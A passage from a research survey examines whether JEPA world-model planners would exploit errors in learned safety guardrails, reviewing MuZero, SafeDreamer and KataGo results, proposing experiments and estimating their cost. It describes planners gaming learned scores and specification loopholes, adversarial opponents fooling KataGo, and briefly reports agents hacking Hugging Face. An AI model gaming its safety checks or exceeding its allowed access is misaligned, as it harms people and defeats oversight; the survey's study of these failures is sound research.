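A planner that searches can also avoid exploiting errors in its world model. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes an agent that improves its actions by following the slope of the predicted reward. In 30 test episodes of swinging up a two-jointed pendulum, predicted and actual rewards nearly matched. The paper suggests that this is because the agent uses a short planning horizon and replans at every step, but it reports the comparison for only this task.

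### What extra search adds to MuZero

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, measured how much MuZero gains from search. Across eight tasks, they compared versions that used search for different purposes, on a scale where a random policy scores 0% and full MuZero scores 100%.

| Use of search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Almost none (one step ahead) | 46.7% |
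| To compute what the policy should learn | 68.5% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both | 90.3% |
| Both, and to choose actions in the final test | 100% |

Most of the benefit therefore came during training. In a separate test on seven of the tasks, searching at decision time added only 7.4 percentage points over using the trained policy alone. The normal setting was 10 to 50 simulations per move, and raising it to 625 lowered the score by a median of 4.7 points. More search helped slightly on two tasks and hurt in Minipacman, a simplified version of Pac-Man.

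When the Minipacman agents faced new mazes, their scores dropped sharply if they planned with more than 125 simulations. With the real simulator in place of the learned model, the drop began only at 3,125 simulations. Scores still dropped because the value network was also wrong about some states. Even with the real simulator, a breadth-first search, which tries every action without the policy's guidance, did far worse than no search. It tended to choose unusual actions whose value the network overestimated.

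*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) examined errors in the learned model. The researchers trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole (balancing a pole) and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. An agent's model predicted rewards less accurately for action sequences the agent was less likely to choose. The researchers then removed the policy's guidance from the search and replaced the value network with random play inside the model, so that the result depended mainly on the model. This search did poorly on Cart Pole and failed completely on Lunar Lander and Breakout.

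This second result is the more worrying of the two for JEPA planners, because CEM also searches without a trained policy. MuZero's policy network steers the search towards actions for which the model is accurate, while a standard JEPA planner has only cruder limits, such as a cap on the size of each movement. However, a JEPA learns to predict whole embeddings, which may help it to predict the effects of unfamiliar actions better than MuZero's model, which learns only from the rewards, values and policies it has to predict. He, Moerland and colleagues expect that other training methods might generalise better when data are scarce.

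Search at decision time gives MuZero only a small gain because its policy already plays well. This result applies less well to a JEPA planner without a policy, which starts from random plans. Zhang and Li found that a much larger search raised such a planner's success on every task they tried. However, the decline in MuZero's performance under heavier search resembles the overoptimization that Tian and colleagues measured in DINO-WM.

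### A guardrail that worked in Dreamer

*SafeDreamer* adds a learned safety cost to DreamerV3 and has two main forms. One searches at decision time with a constrained version of CEM, comparing about 3,000 plans, each 15 steps long. The other trains a policy in imagination and raises the weight on the safety cost for as long as predicted violations exceed a limit. The table compares this trained policy with ordinary DreamerV3, which receives no safety cost. In Car-Racing, the cost is 1 for every step in which a wheel skids. In FormulaOne, a Safety-Gymnasium task, the robot has to avoid barriers and fences.

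| Task | Agent | Reward per episode | Safety cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing | DreamerV3 | 775.1 | 580.1 |
| Car-Racing | SafeDreamer | 763.1 | 0.04 |
| FormulaOne | DreamerV3 | 32.2 | 56.4 |
| FormulaOne | SafeDreamer | 25.3 | 0.43 |

The skidding was almost entirely avoidable, and preventing it lowered the reward by less than 2%. DreamerV3 skidded because nothing in its reward discouraged it, so this was indifference to an unlisted harm rather than specification gaming. The result supports LeCun's view that designers can add a safety objective with little loss of task performance. But the agent learned from its mistakes in the real environment, and the agents on five other Safety-Gymnasium tasks trained for two million steps. A robot near people cannot learn from collisions this way.

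Of the two forms, the planner earned more reward among moving obstacles, while the trained policy was better at a task that required wedging the robot's head into a gap in a box. Another planner in the study used the real simulator as its model and still struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles. According to the paper, it planned only 15 steps ahead and had no estimate of the dangers beyond that.

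The learned cost network also gave slightly positive values in completely safe states, so a limit of zero could make the planner reject every plan. The team set the limit to 2 for tasks with camera images. A JEPA guardrail would need a similar tolerance, and a tester should check that the planner doesn't use that tolerance to commit real violations.

### Go programs and trained opponents

Go programs search with the exact rules of the game, so they show the effect of errors in the learned evaluation alone. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes opponents trained specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs. They won more than 97% of games when KataGo ran at superhuman settings. They didn't play Go well, but they led KataGo into serious blunders. The same strategy beat other strong programs, and human experts could learn it.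 It still worked after KataGo had trained against it.

The blunders happened because KataGo misjudged positions and its search failed to correct the errors. Its model of the rules was correct, so this was not model exploitation. The weakness persisted, which supports Byrnes's claim that such failures are hard to patch. However, the attack came from an outside opponent, and a robot setting a table has none. The closest equivalent is the robot's own planner, which searches for plans that a guardrail network will accept, but with far less effort than an opponent trained to attack.

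### How far the findings carry over

| Finding | How the agent scores outcomes | Training data | How it chooses actions | Relevance to JEPA planners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream scores misled in Doom (Ha and Schmidhuber) | Predicted survival | Fixed, from random play | Trained policy | High for models that predict one future from fixed data |
| The dream hid a collapse (Kieto) | Game reward on predicted states | Fresh | Trained policy | High for the need to test in reality, low for the collapse itself |
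| Extra search added little (Hamrick and colleagues) | Learned reward and value | Fresh | Search guided by a policy | Low, since most JEPA planners have no policy to fall back on |
| Free search failed (He, Moerland and colleagues) | Learned reward | Fresh | Search without guidance | Fairly high, although JEPAs learn from richer targets |
| A safety cost nearly ended violations (*SafeDreamer*) | Learned reward and safety cost | Fresh | Both kinds | Moderate, since most JEPA planners cannot learn from their own violations |
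| Agents exploited a frozen reward (*The Effects of Reward Misspecification*) | Learned reward | Fresh | Trained policy | High for guardrail networks, low for distance to a goal |
| Opponents beat KataGo (Wang and colleagues) | Learned value | Fresh, from self-play | Search guided by a policy | Moderate for guardrail networks, none for prediction errors |

Evidence from Dreamer and MuZero may apply to JEPA planners because all these agents optimise a score that depends on learned predictions. Strong optimisation should find errors in that score whether the agent trains a policy or searches through plans. JEPA planners might be even more vulnerable, because they usually learn from fixed recordings and have no trained policy to keep them near familiar actions. The most successful agents in the table had fresh experience, a policy that restrained them, or both.

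Defenders of JEPA planners can reply that training a policy creates much more pressure to exploit the model than planning does. Kieto's policy trained on about 135,000 imagined steps per second, whereas V-JEPA 2-AC compares 8,000 plans and then starts again from a new camera image. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) states that a prediction error in planning affects the choice of the next action, but in imagined training it spreads through the policy and value updates, so it can affect many later situations. Defenders can add that the distance to a goal image is harder to game than a learned reward.

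The reply is stronger for the task cost than for guardrails, because a network that recognises spills or hands produces a learned score, much as a reward predictor does, and replanning cannot undo a collision.

Training a policy can also be safer than planning for some kinds of error. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, shows that random reward errors averaging zero add noise to a standard method of policy training but do not bias it. More imagined runs reduce this noise. By contrast, a planner that keeps the best-scoring plans favours those whose scores were raised by error. Policy training loses this advantage if a frozen network makes the same mistake every time it evaluates a state, because averaging cannot remove that mistake.

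### Both kinds of agent in one world

Giving both kinds of agent the same world, model and guardrail could test the disagreement over transfer. *SafeDreamer* came close by running a planner and a trained policy in the same environments. But each agent collected its own data and trained its own world model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how they choose actions. *Normalizing Flows are Capable World Models* (2026) shows that one type of model can support both planning and policy training. It used the model to plan in Flappy Bird and to train a policy on imagined experience in Atari Boxing, with a separate model for each game.

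In the proposed experiment, a team would train one JEPA on fixed recordings from a Safety-Gymnasium task, then freeze it along with a task cost and a guardrail network. One agent would search with CEM, and another would train a policy on the model's predictions. A third would start its CEM search from the actions that policy outputs, to test whether a policy protects the search as it does in MuZero.

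The agents should use equal amounts of computation, measured in model predictions. If CEM scores 9,000 five-step plans for each decision, 300 episodes with ten decisions each need 135 million predictions. The same number would give the policy nine million imagined 15-step sequences. The team would repeat the comparison with a tenth of that computation and with ten times as much.

The world should also contain a deliberate gap between the written rule and the intended one. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) built such a gap into a small cleaning task to measure exactly how well a remedy worked. In the proposed test, the written rule could penalise only hazards that the robot's front camera can see, so an agent could reverse through a hazard without breaking the rule. The simulator would count these violations separately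 from those in which the model wrongly predicted a clear path.

If violations caused by wrong predictions rise with computation for both agents, the Dreamer record is good evidence about JEPA planners. The dream experiments overstate the danger if these violations rise only for the trained policy, and understate it if they rise only for CEM. A second round could retrain the model on each agent's own episodes, as Kieto did, to measure how much of the problem comes from fixed data. Reversing through hazards should continue after retraining, because the model would only get better at predicting that the front camera will see nothing.

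## Why neither side has run a decisive test

Neither LeCun's supporters nor his critics appear to have published a test of how well a fixed guardrail works as the planner searches more. The partial tests come mostly from robotics and machine-learning groups whose main aim is to improve planners.

### Who ran the partial tests

| Team | Where the authors work | Question | Guardrail tested |
|---|---|---|---|
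| Kim and colleagues | Toyota's North American research arm and the universities of Michigan and Illinois | Can a calibrated shield keep a parking vehicle within its limits? | Yes |
| Zhong and colleagues | A Chinese robotics company | Do a fixed shield and a JEPA ranking reduce collisions? | Yes |
| Jia and colleagues | Seven universities in China and Singapore, and the company Fullive-AI | Do plans fail because of the search or the scoring? | No |
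| Zhang and Li | The University of Southern California and Aalto University in Finland | Does the predicted cost pick good actions? | No |
| Assran and colleagues | Mainly Meta | Can a robot reach a goal image in an unfamiliar laboratory? | No |

Several other studies, including Singh's, Chen's and Kieto's, have one author each. LeCun and his collaborators have studied how world models fail, in papers on what JEPA training can leave out of an embedding and on how errors affect training in imagination, but those papers don't test a guardrail.

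On the critics' side, Byrnes's post and the paper by Bengio and colleagues present arguments rather than experiments. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build the Scientist AI that the paper proposes. The Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British research funding agency, pursues the kind of mathematical guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues want. Both organisations are developing alternatives to an unverified planner, so looking for weaknesses in a JEPA planner is not their main task. But the table lists only a few published studies, so it does not rule out that LawZero, ARIA or a government AI institute has tested such a planner.

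### AMI Labs

AMI Labs, LeCun's startup, has the clearest commercial interest in the answer. On its home page, the company promises AI systems that are "controllable and safe" and that plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails". The intended uses include industrial process control, robotics, wearable devices and healthcare. The page includes no test results or explanation of how the guardrails would work.

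AMI raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). This was reportedly Europe's largest ever seed round (a startup's first major funding). LeCun is executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun, who co-founded the health-AI company Nabla, is chief executive. In early June, the company had about a dozen staff and no product. LeCun has indicated that it may not have one for about five years, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch.

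AMI could therefore easily pay for a guardrail test, but it has no customers who could demand one.

### No released guardrail

V-JEPA 2-AC caps the size of each movement but has no guardrail. Assran and colleagues don't mention safety limits when they discuss the limitations of their robot experiments. Anyone testing LeCun's proposal on this system has to build the guardrail first, and LeCun's supporters can then blame a failure on whoever built it.

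The necessary parts existed separately for some time. In August 2026, Zhong and colleagues reviewed earlier systems and found a mature literature on fixed-rule filters and successful work on using a learned model to screen a robot's actions. But they found no design that combined the two and also reported whether its risk estimates were calibrated, meaning that events given a 10% risk happen about 10% of the time.

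JEPA-Shield followed in November, but it is built for parking. Its network for marking unsafe areas is trained on images with every pixel labelled safe or unsafe, and the training penalises missed hazards more heavily than false alarms. A kitchen robot would need new labels, and it could not rely on JEPA-Shield's assumption that the surroundings stay still.

The method in *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) might carry over to other tasks more easily. Its safety filter compares the embedding the model predicted with the one computed from the next camera image. When the two disagree, the filter widens its margin and uses the lowest safety estimate among the states within that margin. Cao and Bansal point out that other warning signs, such as disagreement among several models, can stay small even when the predictions are wrong.

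Their filter would still need a trained safety estimate for each limit. It also detects an error only after the robot has acted. If an extensive search picks a plan with an unusually large error, the robot could hit someone before the margin widens.

Recent history suggests that the lack of a released guardrail matters. Between September and November 2026, Jia and colleagues, Zhang and Li, and Tian and colleagues all published tests of planners that used released world models. These teams had no stake in the dispute, and they looked for weaknesses within a year of the models' release. A released guardrail might attract the same attention.

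But this cannot be the whole explanation, because a critic could add a simple guardrail to one of the released models by training a small network on simulator labels. Testing that system could show whether violations increase with more search, even though the system would not represent LeCun's best design.

### Short horizons and more urgent targets

JEPA planners have short horizons, which helps explain why nobody has tested them for instrumental subgoals. Short horizons don't prevent the main guardrail experiment, because a planner can find an error in a guardrail with a plan of five steps, or even one.

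Safety researchers also have more urgent systems to study. Companies already deploy language-model agents, and in July 2026 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No JEPA planner is in comparable use.

Some researchers have asked nearly the same question about those agents. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), a world model receives a proposed action and a set of safety rules. It predicts whether a later state will be risky and which rules it would break, and gives a reason in words. Giving these predictions more influence over the agent did not steadily make it safer. This guardrail helped in some combinations of model and environment, but it could reduce the number of completed tasks and needed much more computation.

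Researchers have studied the safety of world models. *Towards Safe World Models* draws on 163 works and covers model exploitation. Much of this literature comes from robotics and reinforcement learning, where a typical study proposes a safer method and compares it with older ones. Researchers running such a study have no reason to keep strengthening the planner's search until their own method fails.

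### Confidence on both sides

In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The headline applies the phrase "zero concerns" to extinction, but in the article it refers to recent incidents with rogue agents, including the attack on Hugging Face. LeCun called those incidents "totally preventable" and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes.

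LeCun added that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". Critics could agree, since they worry that an agent will follow an incomplete objective exactly as written. His remark about sandboxes also applies to his own plan, which relies on sandboxes to find bad objectives before deployment.

Yann LeCun expects that, at best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path to human-level intelligence, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). But he says in a conversation published in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that he has no doubt machines will one day match humans in every domain.

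This confidence explains why he might see no urgency in testing for extinction risks, but it doesn't explain well the lack of tests for ordinary injuries, which his company will have to prevent in any robot it sells. The Korean news report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) covers remarks he made in Seoul in October. He called an AI takeover science fiction and said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He also said that future robots must be able to do things they were not trained to do. A guardrail test is more important for such robots because a learned model's predictions are usually least reliable in situations it was not trained on.

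Critics may have a different reason to skip the experiment. If a small planner broke its guardrail, that would only confirm what Byrnes and Bengio already expect, and if it didn't, they could reply that the planner was too weak. Neither result would change their minds much, so the test may not seem worth months of work. This is an inference from their published positions, and neither has given this reason.

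Distrust adds to the problem. LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", and said he meant effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. He could dismiss a violation found by someone from that movement, and critics could dismiss an AMI Labs test that found none. The two sides also haven't agreed on a violation rate, a search budget or a model size that would settle the question.

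### What the test would cost

Assran and colleagues measured V-JEPA 2-AC's 16 seconds per action on one Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, with plans of a single action. At that speed, 300 episodes of 20 actions each would take

$$300\times 20\times 16\ \text{seconds}=96{,}000\ \text{seconds}\approx 27\ \text{hours}.$$

If the planning time grows in proportion to the number of candidates, five budgets that double each time would take

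$$(1+2+4+8+16)\times 26.7\approx 830\ \text{hours},$$

or about five weeks. The table shows how the estimate changes with the design of the test. A five-step plan needs five predictions instead of one, so its row assumes that each candidate takes five times as long.

| Test with 300 episodes per budget | Time on one card |
|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC, 8,000 candidates per action | 27 hours |
| V-JEPA 2-AC, five budgets from 8,000 to 128,000 | 830 hours |
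| The same five budgets with five-step plans | 4,100 hours |
| V-JEPA 2-AC, eight budgets from 8,000 to about a million | 6,800 hours |
| Cosmos, five budgets from 800 to 12,800 | 12,400 hours |

The last row uses four minutes per action, the time that the video generator Cosmos needs. Computing time would be a more convincing explanation for the lack of a decisive test if video generators were the only world models available.

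The 830-hour test would cost $830, assuming a graphics card rents for $1 per hour. Comparing a penalty, a hard constraint and a shield, plus two control conditions, would raise the cost to about $4,100. The episodes are independent, so ten cards could finish the basic test in three and a half days. Testing LeWorldModel in a simple environment would take much less time.

A simulator labels its scenes automatically, but people have to label real images for a guardrail network. Marking 5,000 images as safe or unsafe would take about 42 hours at 30 seconds each. Outlining every hazard, at five minutes per image, would take about 420 hours and cost about $12,500 at an assumed wage of $30 an hour.

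If each action on a real arm takes two seconds and resetting the scene takes three minutes per episode, the movements and resets for five budgets would add about 92 hours to the 830 hours of planning. Someone would have to supervise the robot for about 23 working weeks, and the arm would stand still for 90% of that time while the planner searched. Because CEM can score the candidates within a round in parallel, extra cards could keep every decision at 16 seconds and reduce the total to about 225 hours, or less than six working weeks.

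Cost is therefore a poor explanation for the lack of a simulator test, which would cost less than many research groups spend on travel. It better explains why nobody has tried such a test on a real robot arm or run the tens of thousands of episodes needed to show that violations are very rare. The largest demand is probably on researchers' time, since a careful test could take one person half a year. A result that confirms what half the field already believes may also do little for that person's career.

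### What would change the incentives

VParkBench could serve as a shared parking benchmark with a guardrail included if Toyota's legal review allows its release. A benchmark for the wider dispute would also need a trained world model, a frozen guardrail and scenes that the guardrail's designers have not seen. It should require results at several search budgets, because teams would otherwise tune their systems to a single budget and the ranking would not measure how those systems perform with heavier search.

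Both sides could sign a joint protocol, in what psychologists call an adversarial collaboration. Researchers who disagree design an experiment together, write down their predictions and let a neutral team run it. Supporters of two rival theories of consciousness did this in a large brain-imaging study published in 2025. The results contradicted important predictions of both theories, but neither camp gave up its theory. A joint protocol may therefore fail to produce agreement, but it makes the predictions much harder to reinterpret afterwards.

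A guardrail test has an advantage over that study because a simulator can record exactly whether the gripper touched the hand. LeCun's supporters could provide the guardrail, the critics could specify the search, and a robotics group with no stake in the outcome could keep the test scenes secret. Bengio's side would have more reason to take part if the protocol also tested a separate checker modelled on the Scientist AI, since LawZero could then learn whether its proposal withstands the same search.

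Committing to a method in advance is practical in this field. Jia and colleagues froze a rule for choosing between two ways of using recorded demonstrations, then tested it on 960 new episodes. Using the rule solved 678 episodes, compared with 530 for the better of the two methods alone. Their experiment did not involve guardrails, but a team could freeze a guardrail before testing in the same way.

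A funder could pay a fixed sum for each plan that a frozen guardrail accepts but that breaks the guardrail's limit in the simulator. After each round, the designers would repair the guardrail and the search would start again. The effort needed to find the next violation would directly measure whether repairs work, which LeCun and Byrnes disagree about. The funder should pay only for violations with clearly different causes, or participants could collect hundreds of rewards for small variations on one plan.

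Customers, insurers and regulators ask for evidence once a commercial product can injure someone. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun gives automatic emergency braking as an example of AI that saves lives. It became mandatory in Europe, and he credits it with 40% fewer frontal collisions. Measuring that reduction requires having cars with the system on the road and counting their crashes. Toyota's part in JEPA-Shield suggests that carmakers may have a reason to test these planners before AMI Labs has anything to sell.

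Deployment would not necessarily produce the experiment needed to settle the dispute. A manufacturer has to show that its robot is safe at the search budget it ships with, and has little reason to test it at a hundred times that budget. It may also keep its failures private. A regulator could require manufacturers to test at budgets well above the one they ship with and to publish every violation.
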